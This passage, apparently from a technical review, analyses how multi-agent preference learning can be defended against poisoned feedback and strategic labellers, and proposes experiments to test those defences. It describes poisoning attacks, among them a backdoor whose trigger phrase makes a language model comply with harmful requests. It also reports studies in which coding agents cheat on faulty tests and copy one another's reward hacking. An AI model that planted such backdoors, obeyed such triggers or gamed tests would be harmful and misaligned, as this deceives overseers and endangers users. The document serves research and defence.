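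The substitute is the same for every agent and doesn't change with the current rewards, so it pushes all agents' rewards in one fixed direction, towards rewards under which μ beats μ_ref by as much as possible. The true slope generally differs between agents, because each has its own best deviation, and it can change when a different deviation becomes the best one. Swapping the names of μ and μ_ref would reverse the substitute's direction, although it changes nothing about the game. If the same policy generated both trajectories in each pair, the substitute is zero apart from estimation error, and the search stays near its random starting point.

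Appendix B of the paper justifies the substitute only for movements from one reward function in the confidence set to another, which is narrower than the term "gradient" suggests. These reward functions all explain the labels about equally well, so they nearly agree on how much better one covered policy is than another. Moving between them therefore hardly changes the gap of π* or the difference between μ and μ_ref. The substitute is accurate along these directions because both slopes are nearly zero there, so a substitute of exactly zero would satisfy the same inequality.

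The search adds nothing to the guarantee, because one of the paper's lemmas already limits the gap of π* under every reward function in the confidence set. The gap under the worst of these functions can exceed the gap under any other by no more than that limit, so the learner could use any member of the set, such as the trimmed estimate, and skip the T₁ steps.

The last part of the proof has a more serious problem. Its first line bounds the learned policy's gap under the true rewards, which the theorem is meant to establish, but the lemma it cites bounds the gap only under the estimated rewards used to choose that policy. The two gaps can differ because the comparisons may not cover the learned policy.

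The algorithm partly protects against this by widening the estimated gap by a bonus, which is larger for joint actions that are rare in the data. In a one-step game where each joint action has its own feature and ε is 1 percent, a joint action that makes up 0.8 percent of the data gets almost four times the bonus of one that makes up 25 percent. But the bonus depends on how often behaviour appears in the data, not on what people compared it with, so it doesn't directly measure how uncertain the rewards are.

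A simple repair seems to be for the learner to compute each joint policy's largest estimated gap over the whole confidence set, rather than fix one reward function, and return the policy for which this gap is smallest. The true rewards are in the set with high probability, so this smallest value limits the learned policy's true gap. It can't be larger than π*'s largest estimated gap over the set, which the paper's lemma already bounds. This gives the same √ε, but needs more computation in an algorithm that is already infeasible.

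### Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium

The third algorithm looks for a CCE, which is much easier to compute. It estimates rewards as before and works backwards from the last step, but it no longer tests every joint policy. At each step, the agents play a simulated one-step game for T₂ rounds using Optimistic Hedge, a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. The algorithm then averages their joint play.

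In each round of Hedge, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × payoff), where η sets the learning speed, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The "optimistic" version counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, in effect predicting that the next payoff will resemble the latest. When all agents use the optimistic version, the average gain any of them could have made by sticking to one action shrinks roughly like 1/T₂, compared with 1/√T₂ for ordinary Hedge.

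Anyone implementing the algorithm has to fill in some details. The printed pseudocode has no prediction term, so it describes ordinary Hedge. It also takes each agent's losses as fixed inputs, but the guarantee requires computing them in every round from payoffs against the other agents' current policies. The average has to be over joint play, because averaging each agent's policy separately would lose the correlation and could leave one agent hunting stag while the other hunts hare.

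The bound omits logarithms that greatly increase the number of rounds needed. Without them, the optimisation term Hn²/T₂ falls to 0.1 after 450 rounds with five steps and three agents. Including the fourth power of log T₂ from the underlying result raises this to about 43 million rounds.

The algorithm, which Nika and colleagues call computationally efficient, runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial. One term in the running time is (nd)^log(1/ε). With three agents (n) and ten features (d), this term is about 6 million at ε = 1 percent and 16 billion at ε = 0.1 percent, using natural logarithms. The stated running time includes each agent's own actions but apparently not the combinations of the other agents' actions, and every payoff is an average over those combinations. With ten agents and four actions each, there are 262,144 such combinations for each agent,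 so a large group would have to estimate the averages by sampling.

The proof of this algorithm's theorem is missing the same step as the previous proof. It uses two inequalities for the learned policy, but the paper proves them only for π*. The repair above doesn't transfer directly, because Optimistic Hedge runs on one reward function at a time.

The agents start from random policies. If those policies choose Stag and Hare with nearly equal probability, the small reward error that switched the agents from Stag to Hare would do the same under this algorithm, without creating any CCE gap.

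### How the bounds compare

The table lists the bounds from Mandal and colleagues for one agent, from the 2024 paper for zero-sum games, and from the 2026 paper for general games. It leaves out random error, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

| Setting | Coverage | Power of ε | Factor for n agents | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Uniform | Nearly ε | None | One run of a robust learner |
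| One agent | Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | None | About H^1.5 d⁵/ε³ runs |
| One agent | The same, plus generalised coverage ratio | √ε | None | About 1/ε runs |
| Two agents, zero-sum | Uniform, in the corrupted data | ε | Always two agents | Two zero-sum games per state and step |
| Two agents, zero-sum | Unilateral, in the clean data | √ε | Always two agents | Two zero-sum games per state and step |
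| Several agents, Nash | Uniform | Nearly ε | n | Infeasible search |
| Several agents, Nash | Unilateral | √ε | n | Infeasible search |
| Several agents, CCE | Unilateral | √ε | n, plus n²/T₂ | Quasi-polynomial |

The factor n arises because the Nash gap is a sum over agents. The proofs bound each agent's possible gain separately, much as for a single agent, and then add the n bounds. Dividing the total by n gives a bound on the average gain per agent, with the same power of ε as in the single-agent case. So if the missing steps can be filled in, these bounds give no sign that interaction amplifies poison, though as upper bounds they can't rule it out.

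Group size also affects quantities that the table treats as fixed, including the environment's coverage constant C_P, whose square root appears in the denominator of the unilateral bound. In a one-step game where each joint action has its own feature and the equilibrium is deterministic, C_P is at most one divided by the number of joint actions that the data must cover. With four actions per agent, this limit is 1/4 for one agent, 1/10 for three and 1/31 for ten, so the minimum value of 1/√C_P rises from 2 to 3.2 to 5.6. The number of features d rises from 4 to 64 to about a million, unless joint actions share features. The bound is proportional to n only if coverage does not worsen and d does not increase as the group grows.

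Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for unilateral coverage. The known lower bounds are proportional to ε, so it is open whether √ε reflects what an attacker can do or only the limits of current proofs.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Written out, without constants and logarithms, the bound for a Nash equilibrium under unilateral coverage is

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) × n × (H^2.5 × d^0.75 × √ε + H² × √(poly(d)/m))

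where C_R is the coverage constant for the comparisons, m is the number of samples and poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial in d. The last term becomes negligible with enough data. Suppose there are three agents and ten features, set the coverage factor at the front to one, and ignore the hidden constants. For five steps and 1 percent corruption, the remaining part is 3 × 55.9 × 5.62 × 0.1, or about 94.

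In the theory, rewards lie between −√d and √d at each step, so no agent can gain more than 2H√d = 31.6 by deviating. The largest possible gap for three agents is therefore about 95, so a bound of 94 guarantees almost nothing.

| Steps | Bound at ε = 1% | Largest possible gap | ε at which the bound is a tenth of the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 19 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 38 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 94 | 95 | 0.010% |
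| 10 | 533 | 190 | 0.0013% |

The number of agents does not affect this comparison, because both the bound and the largest gap are proportional to n. The length of the task does. For a five-step task, the bound falls to a tenth of the largest gap only if the attacker controls no more than one sample in 10,000.

The bound for one step looks much better, but it depends on generous assumptions. If C_R and C_P are both 0.1, the bound rises from 1.7 to 10.7. Its reward part also contains the constant from the previous section that converts errors in label probabilities into errors in rewards. With ten features and one step, two outcomes can differ in reward by up to 6.3, which makes this constant about 560. The bound is useful only if the rewards of the outcomes that people compare are known to be close.

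The bound has a better power of ε under uniform coverage, but it is still too large to be informative in the five-step case. With the same numbers and a 5 percent chance of failure, the reward term alone is about 377/ξ_R. The coverage constant ξ_R can't exceed 2 here, so the bound is at least 188, about twice the largest possible gap.

These figures are limits on what the theorems guarantee, but the algorithms may do much better in practice. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so there is no evidence either way. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations for their single-agent methods, in a large grid world.

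The theory also requires rewards and transitions to be linear in known features, which rarely holds for agents built on neural networks. Extending it to more general models is harder with preference data than with logged rewards. Existing work on those models measures corruption by how far it disturbs the relation between rewards and future values, which cannot be computed from a dataset of comparisons because it contains no rewards.

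### KL regularisation instead of pessimism

Some recent methods drop confidence sets altogether and penalise each agent for moving away from a known reference policy. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference, divided by a number η, so a larger η gives the agents more freedom. Against fixed partners, an agent's best policy is then proportional to

(reference probability of the action) × exp(η × estimated reward)

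An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks in the data.

Chen and Zhang, whose coverage condition also uses the reference policy, prove that the error of such a Nash equilibrium shrinks like 1/m in one-step games, rather than the usual 1/√m, where m is again the number of samples. This happens because when the learner misjudges the reward of its chosen joint policy, the value of staying with that policy and the value of the best deviation shift by the same amount to a first approximation, so the difference between them hardly changes. If every estimated reward is within δ of the truth, the remaining error is at most ηδ²/2 per agent. In a CCE, the agents' actions are correlated and the two shifts no longer match, so the error shrinks only like 1/√m. The CCE algorithm uses simple repeated updates, while the Nash version assumes that a separate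 method can compute the equilibrium.

Neither result covers poisoned data. The learner fits rewards by ordinary least squares, and the proofs assume independent noise with mean zero, so an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data can cause an error that more data won't remove. The limit of ηδ²/2 holds whatever caused the error, so it may appear to protect against poison, though it is only 0.02 per agent when η = 1 and δ = 0.2.

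The regularised Nash gap can be small even when an attack has greatly changed the agents' behaviour, as in Stag and Hare. If the reference policy chooses each action half the time and η is 1, the regularised equilibrium is the same as under the noise-only rule at T = 1, where the attack on Hare's reward cut each agent's chance of choosing Stag from 0.75 to 0.25. The regularised Nash gap after the attack is only about 0.004 per agent.

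A better reference policy helps much more. If the reference policy chooses Stag 90 percent of the time, the same attack lowers each agent's chance of choosing Stag only from 0.986 to 0.982, and its payoff from 3.91 to 3.89. The protection comes from prior knowledge that the attacker couldn't alter, so a reference policy copied from the poisoned log wouldn't provide it.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rate to zero-sum games with several steps. It also gives a practical version in which both players repeatedly adjust their policies to each other. The last policies approach the equilibrium without averaging. This paper too assumes numerical rewards with ordinary random noise and no attacker.

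The theorem also has a condition that makes it almost empty as printed. Let α be the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. After rearrangement, the condition is

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

The right side of the condition is at most 0.25. If a reference policy randomises between two or more actions, its α is at most one half, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69. So only a deterministic reference satisfies the condition, and the KL penalty then forces the players to copy it exactly. Chen and colleagues would have to weaken the condition for the fast rate to apply to any game with something to learn.

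Robust regression could replace ordinary least squares in these methods, much as it does in the 2024 zero-sum algorithm, though neither paper tries this. Robust regression would limit the reward error δ, but whether the agents keep hunting stag when δ is small would still depend on the choice of reference policy.

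## Handling feedback from people with a stake in the result

The defences described so far rely on most of the data being reported honestly. That is a reasonable assumption when an outsider tampers with 1 percent of a dataset, but much less reasonable when the firm that owns each agent also provides its feedback, because every firm may then have a reason to misreport a little.

One false label corrupts a sample, so small amounts of misreporting by many firms add up. If ten firms each give false answers on a random 7 percent of the same comparisons, epsilon is 52 percent, which is too high for the guarantees Nika and colleagues prove. If each firm gives false answers on 30 percent, epsilon is 97 percent.

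Counting false labels separately for each agent doesn't solve the problem, because all of an agent's labels come from one source. Suppose a firm answers as if a reward difference of 1 were 2. The better outcome then gets 88 percent of the labels instead of 73, so the firm has changed about 15 percent of them. The labels still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong rewards. Trimmed maximum likelihood has no honest majority to compare these labels with, so it only adds to the exaggeration.

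In another respect, epsilon-corruption is too pessimistic. It allows for an attacker who will do anything, whereas a self-interested labeller misreports only when there is something to gain. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) therefore treat malicious and strategic users as separate problems, and warn that discarding outliers can silence people who hold minority views. They propose instead making training strategyproof, so that no labeller gains by misreporting preferences, which doesn't require an honest majority to begin with.

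### Why a median removes the incentive to exaggerate

Suppose three labellers want a setting to be 0, 0.2 and 1, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own value. If all three report honestly and the system averages the reports, the result is 0.4. The third labeller can report 2.8 instead and get exactly 1. The others can respond with negative numbers, and no set of reports is stable. Restricting reports to the range from 0 to 1 stops the third labeller from doing this, but the second can still report 0 and pull the average down to 0.33, which is closer to the 0.2 it wants.

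With the median, the result is 0.2 as long as the third labeller reports at least 0.2. A lower report could only move the result further from 1. Similarly, the first labeller can't lower the result, and would raise it by reporting more than 0.2. The second already has the result it wants.

The median doesn't necessarily make people worse off. In this example, the labellers' distances from the result add up to 1.0 with the median and 1.2 with the average. But the median can do worse when the numbers are reward weights and the aim is a high average reward. Suppose a policy can set some feature of its behaviour anywhere from −1 to 1, and the labellers' weights on it are −0.1, −0.1 and 1. The average weight is positive, so a learner that uses the average sets the feature to 1, for an average reward of 0.27. The median weight is −0.1, so a learner that uses the median sets the feature to −1, for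 an average reward of −0.27. The median lets two labellers who hardly care overrule one who cares a lot, but if the learner took account of how much the third labeller cares, the other two could gain by exaggerating.

When there are several features, taking the median weight for each one separately can also miss improvements that everyone would welcome. If three labellers each put a weight of 1 on a different feature and 0 on the other two, all three medians are zero. The learner then gets no reward for raising any of the features, although raising all of them would benefit everyone.

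### What one strategic labeller can do, and the cost of preventing it

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a single policy, not a group of agents, for k labellers who want different things. Each labeller receives a fixed set of comparisons and answers them according to its true reward function or an invented one. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise its expected true reward by using an invented reward function instead of answering honestly, whatever data the others provide.

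The following example adapts their proof that one labeller can do great damage. Ten labellers each have a weight of 0.1 on feature 1, and an eleventh has a weight of 1 on feature 2. The policy must choose between two options:

- Option A contains 0.99 of feature 1, so its true total reward is 0.99.
- Option B contains 0.1 of feature 2 and 0.995 of feature 3, which nobody cares about, so its true total reward is 0.1.

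With honest labels, a method that maximises average reward chooses A. If the eleventh labeller pretends to have a weight of 1 on feature 3 and none on the others, B appears to be worth 0.995 and the method chooses it instead. The eleventh labeller gains 0.1, and the total falls by 90 percent. The loss approaches 100 percent as B's real benefit approaches zero.

This worst case depends on the majority having weak preferences. Weights can't exceed 1 here, so if the other ten labellers had weights of 1 on feature 1, option A would be worth 9.9 and no single misreport could overturn it.

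Preventing manipulation altogether can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The limit is 25 percent with four labellers and 10 percent with ten. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if at least three outcomes can win, a deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate must always choose the same voter's favourite.

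Following a single labeller can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite option, worth 1 to that labeller and nothing to the others, while one compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise has an average reward of 0.99, while following any one labeller gives an average of 0.1, even if that labeller is picked at random (random dictatorship).

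*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that another option is a separate vote on each choice the model will face. Each vote records which option a labeller prefers but not how strongly, so exaggeration has no effect. As with the median, a strong preference counts the same as a weak one.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

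Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the worst case by adding assumptions and allowing a small incentive to misreport. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit each labeller's reward weights separately by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate.
3. Take one plausible set of weights per labeller and compute the median for each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of plausible medians.
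4. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst plausible median.

The most restrictive assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Under this assumption, and with no estimation error, the policy would depend only on the sign of each median weight. Each labeller wants each feature to be either high or low, and misreporting can only move the median away from the sign they want. The assumption fails whenever raising one feature limits another, for example when both draw on the same limited resource.

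Estimation error leaves some room for manipulation. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the gain from misreporting is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a coverage term. The coverage term depends on every policy, not just the best one, because a misreport could lead the learner to any of them.

If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

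√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage of the best policy. The factor k in the second term makes large panels expensive. With ten features, 100 labellers and 10,000 comparisons each, the terms are 0.32 and 3.2. Reducing the second to 0.1 takes ten million comparisons per labeller.

The first term has a more basic problem. The proof assumes that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as more labellers join, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If two thirds of a large population have a weight of −0.1 and one third have a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.1 while the average is about 0.27. Because the median is negative and the average is positive, the policy moves in the wrong direction however many labellers there are. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, such as a symmetric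 spread of opinions.

### When each labeller has its own agent

Labellers can have a reason to lie even when each agent has only one labeller and the learner doesn't have to combine conflicting preferences into one reward function. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show this in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, where users each enter private information into their own learning agent and the agents then play a game repeatedly. Each agent responds as well as it can to the others, but the others also respond to it, so its user can gain by entering false information.

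In one of their examples, two firms compete in a market where the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.5 to make. If both are honest, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 0.375, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the dishonest firm earns 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to lie, and when neither firm can gain by changing its report, both report a cost of 0.4 and each earns only 1/50.

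The incentive is stronger in the ten-firm market from the earlier section on poisoning a single agent. There, the attack that made one firm overproduce also raised its profit, so the firm would gladly poison its own feedback. Its best misreport would raise its profit from 13.39 to 40.5 and reduce each rival's to 4.05. If all ten firms misreport until none can gain by changing its report, each earns 1.59. (Their customers benefit, because the price falls from 1.82 to 1.09.)

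Not every game rewards lying. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is stable in a two-firm market if one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs. A lie can also help everyone. Suppose the true reward for Hare in the Stag and Hare game is 2.1. When the agents' rewards differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the agents' losses from deviating alone. Here, that is Hare if their learned rewards for it add up to more than 4. Honest reports add up to 4.2, so both agents hunt hare and receive 2.1. If one labeller reports 1.5 instead, the sum is 3.6, and both hunt stag and receive 4.

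Most of the pessimistic median algorithm doesn't survive the move to several agents:

- The separate fits and confidence sets carry over unchanged.
- The median has nothing to combine when each agent has one labeller. Taking it across agents would give them all the same goal. A panel of several labellers per agent would make it useful again, unless they all work for the same firm.
- The assumption about features fails in Stag and Hare if each outcome has its own feature. The average features are then the probabilities of the four outcomes, which must add up to 1.
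- The argument for honesty fails even without estimation error, because a report also changes what the other agents do.

The 1/k limit carries over to multiple agents because, in a game where only agent 1 has a choice but its action affects every labeller's reward, choosing a joint policy is the same problem as choosing one policy for k labellers. Random dictatorship also remains strategyproof if every agent must follow the selected labeller's favourite joint policy, but the other labellers may get almost no reward.

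Payments could restore honest reporting with a smaller loss of reward. A standard scheme selects the joint policy with the highest total reported reward and charges each labeller for the loss that its report causes the others. But that policy may not be an equilibrium, so the agents would have to be bound to follow it. The operator would also need to convert rewards into money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

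### Several attackers with different aims

Outside attackers may also have different aims and may not know about one another. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks on successive training stages of a single language model. In the first stage, the model learned from 24,500 written answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In the second, it learned from preference pairs, either directly through DPO or through a reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

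The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase "I need an honest answer, no games". The researchers measured how often the final model complied with such requests. The table shows results for DPO with the smallest of their four models, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Refusals poisoned in stage 1 | Preference pairs poisoned in stage 2 | Attack success |
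|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The first row shows that clean preference training can hide a backdoor from the first stage. The third row shows that the two attacks reinforce each other, although the second-stage attack was already strong alone. Sanderson and colleagues present the second and third rows as two ways to use the same budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets (0.5 percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples). The combined effect was clearer with PPO, where neither attack achieved much alone, even with 5 percent of the preference pairs poisoned, but together they succeeded on the larger models.

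In all these results, the trigger phrase was the same at both stages, as if one attacker had access to both. When the researchers gave each stage its own phrase, to represent separate attackers, the reinforcement disappeared. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, poisoned 1 percent of the data at each stage and scored the model's answers with a clean reward model. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first attacker's phrase and −5.23 with the second's. With both phrases, the scores were close to those for the second phrase alone, so the later attack dominated. Both attackers aimed for harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't cover attackers with opposing goals.

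In a group of agents, separate attacks can interact even if they target different agents' labels in the same training stage. Suppose two attackers in Stag and Hare each raise a different agent's learned reward for Hare from 1.9 to 2.05. Either change alone brings the sum of the two agents' rewards for Hare to 3.95, and both agents keep hunting stag. Both changes together bring it to 4.1, and both agents switch to Hare. The attackers don't need to know about each other. If one attacker lowered its target's reward by 0.15 instead, the two changes would cancel.

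In the ten-firm market, by contrast, an attack that raises one firm's apparent best output by 5 increases its actual output by 9.09. If a second attacker does the same to another firm, each victim's output rises by only 8.18, because each firm produces less when the other produces more. If the second attacker instead lowers its victim's apparent best output by 5, the first victim's output rises by 10 and the second's falls by 10, so attacks in opposite directions reinforce each other. Testing attacks one at a time can therefore overestimate or underestimate their combined effect.

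*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds on how successfully each group of people can steer a classifier when several groups edit the same dataset at the same time. The bounds depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

### Matching the defence to the contributor

Trimming works against outsiders who control a small share of the data, but it doesn't remove a labeller's reason to lie. Strategyproof rules remove that reason for labellers who want a better result for themselves, but a malicious labeller may not care about its own reward. Under random dictatorship, for example, if one labeller in ten is a saboteur, a saboteur decides the result 10 percent of the time. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, consider both problems in a system that sets prices by polling a network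 of agents. They use separate versions of their method to encourage truthful reports and to detect malicious ones.

The median comes closest to covering both when many labellers share one policy. If two labellers out of five are malicious, the median for each feature still lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Farhadkhani and colleagues achieve something similar by limiting how much each user can influence a shared model, though their guarantee of honest reporting holds only under extra conditions. An outsider who tampers with a little of everyone's data can still shift the median slightly. Trimming each labeller's data before taking the median might limit this, but no published work appears to analyse the combination.

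When each labeller has its own agent, none of these methods protects against both threats without a large loss of reward. The most practical option is to have people other than the agents' owners do the labelling. Each agent could have a panel of independent labellers, and using trimmed fits and a median within the panel would offer some protection against both outsiders and a biased member.

If someone can check the answers later, the operator can also give more weight to labellers who have been accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that such a rule keeps self-interested workers honest when they report on things like traffic, which road sensors can confirm afterwards. The median does worse here because it doesn't shift weight towards the most accurate worker over time. An operator could check a firm's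 claims about its profits against its accounts, but there is no such record for checking pure preferences.

Even with independent panels, whoever assigns the comparisons can still influence the result without a single false label. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past judgements to decide who would rate which chatbot answers, while keeping everyone's workload and each panel's gender balance fixed. Compared with assignments that ignored past judgements, this raised the share of answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and 5 in another. Because nobody lies, epsilon is zero and strategyproofness doesn't prevent the attack. In a separate test with video ratings, fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the assigner's influence.

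## Testing whether a defence holds for a group of agents

No published experiment appears to have tested a defence on several agents trained from poisoned preferences. Nika and colleagues published multi-agent algorithms in March 2026 but ran no experiments on them, and no implementation seems to have appeared since. As a result, nobody knows how well the algorithms would protect a group in practice.

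Researchers have trained groups of agents from preferences in simulators, but without an attacker. Mu and colleagues report that their agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, both on benchmark tasks and on a simulated phone production line. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained in a grid world and a predator-prey game. All the agents try slightly altered policies at once. People compare how each agent's neighbourhood did with and without the changes, and each agent then moves towards or away from its own change. These comparisons contain random errors but no deliberate ones.

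The training method affects how far poisoned feedback can spread. Mu and colleagues combine the agents' fitted rewards into one global reward and train every agent on it. False labels about one agent would therefore change every agent's goal, even before the agents reacted to one another.

### Flipped labels in a single model

Yang, Xu and Lai study attacks on a single model trained by DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). They assume a simple policy whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, whatever the policy's current weights. An attacker can add up these vectors to predict the effect of many flips without retraining the model.

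A defender can use the same fact to calculate a minimum number of flips. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy. g is zero if the target is the policy that clean data would produce, and usually longer for targets further from that policy. The flips have to cancel g, and each shifts the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, which is 10 if β = 0.1 and g has length 2. The attacker may need more if the comparisons differ in many unrelated ways, because their shifts then add up to less.

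In one test, the researchers took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and chose seven to flip. Given only the data and the target, both of their search methods found exactly those seven. The resulting policy was 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean labels, measured as the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities. In their tests on this dataset, the distance from the target was about 0.012.

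However, a successful attack was certain to exist because Yang and colleagues defined the target as the policy that the seven flips would produce. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips, but not how many they would need to cause a particular harm. It also includes no defence and uses a single model, which has no partners whose reactions could make the damage worse.

The calculation is still useful for groups, since Yang and colleagues derive a similar result for fitting linear rewards. A tester could use it to find the fewest flips that would give each agent a particular set of false rewards. But this wouldn't certify the group's behaviour, because a small reward error can switch the agents to another equilibrium.

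### Poison and bad examples in groups of language models

In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) poisoned the connections between language models. The models exchange internal representations instead of text. Small modules called links translate these representations between models, and only the links are trained. The researchers mixed harmful requests and answers into the maths problems used to train the links, then scored each group of models from 0 to 100 on how far it complied with new harmful requests.

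| Poisoned share of training data | Three models in sequence | Two experts and a summariser |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Harm rose steeply as the poison rate increased from 0 to 10 percent, and peaked at a rate of 20 percent in both groups. The researchers didn't test any rate between 0 and 10 percent, so the results don't show what 1 percent would do.

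The experiment also can't show whether larger groups are more vulnerable. Poisoning 10 percent of the data added about 18 points in a group of two models, and about 24 and 49 points in the two groups of three. But the groups used different models and layouts, and no single model was trained on the same poison for comparison.

Training on clean data caused some of the harm. Averaged over the three groups, the score was 6.7 when the models communicated in text, 27.9 with links trained on clean data and 58.2 with 10 percent poison. Comparing the poisoned links only with text would attribute the full 51.5-point increase to the attack, although 21.2 points came from clean training. Checking only performance could miss the attack, since the two-model group's accuracy on a maths benchmark fell by only 1.4 points.

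The poison consisted of example answers rather than preference labels, so this was not a test of poisoned multi-agent RLHF. The models also had no rewards of their own, so there was no equilibrium to disturb and no Nash gap to measure.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) compares agents working alone with agents in groups. In 17 preregistered experiments, language-model agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. In the main model tested, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

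A difference in instructions can be mistaken for a group effect. In one comparison, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone. But only the team agents had been told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid added this sentence to the instructions for lone agents, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in only 4 of 68.

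Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but on another problem, none of them cheated. A test of amplification therefore needs to include more than one problem.

Vaid's agents all had fixed weights, and none was trained on false preferences. They copied bad examples while working, which can happen even if the training data is clean. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to poisoned feedback, because reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating in its source agents. However, that cheating came from reward hacking on coding tasks rather than from false human labels. It then spread to other agents through code, shared memory and written plans. On hard tasks, it could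 grow stronger along a chain of agents even after the source had left.

To show that interaction amplifies the effect of poisoned data, researchers need to test agents trained on clean data and agents trained on poisoned data, each both alone and in a group. For example, poison might raise the rate of harmful behaviour from 5 to 10 percent in lone agents and from 20 to 60 percent in a group. It would then add 5 percentage points in lone agents and 40 in the group, so interaction would account for 35 of those 40 points. Yang and colleagues tested only a lone model, Huzaifa and colleagues tested only groups, and Vaid did not train agents on poisoned data.

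### Separating interaction from thin data

A small game with known rewards is a good place to start, because a tester can calculate each agent's true reward and best deviation exactly. Simulated labellers can then provide Bradley-Terry labels. The tester should keep epsilon and the number of labels per agent fixed while increasing the group from one agent to two, four, eight and more.

The game also has to be equally easy on clean data for every group size. A stag hunt that needs every hunter doesn't meet this condition. If three agents start by choosing at random, an agent's two partners both choose Stag only a quarter of the time. Stag is then worth 1 on average and Hare 1.9, so the agents would learn to hunt hare even without an attack.

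In a better version, the reward for choosing Stag is 4 times the share of the agent's partners who also choose Stag. If partners choose at random, this reward averages 2 for any group size. A lone agent receives 4 for Stag and 1.9 for Hare. In the control game, every agent receives these same rewards whatever the others do.

The control is necessary because larger groups spread their data over more deviations. Suppose 40 agents have 10,000 comparisons, each between everyone hunting stag and one agent hunting hare instead. If the comparisons cover the agents equally, each agent's deviation appears in 250 of them. An attacker can make one agent's deviation look profitable by flipping 98 of those 250 labels, and an epsilon of 1 percent allows 100 flips. With a lone agent, all 10,000 comparisons would involve the same deviation, and the attacker would need about 3,900 flips.

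A large group therefore seems about 40 times easier to poison, but the attack misleads only one agent in 40, and it works equally well in the control. Collecting 1,000 comparisons per deviation wouldn't help, because the attacker would need about 390 flips and could make 400 by corrupting 1 percent of the larger dataset.

The tester can see the effect of interaction by comparing the losses in the two games. In the control, the misled agent loses 2.1 and the others lose nothing. In the stag hunt, each of the other 39 agents also loses about 0.10 because one of its partners has left. The group's total loss is 6.1, so interaction has multiplied the damage by 2.9. The Nash gap is 2.1 in both games because only the misled agent could gain by switching back.

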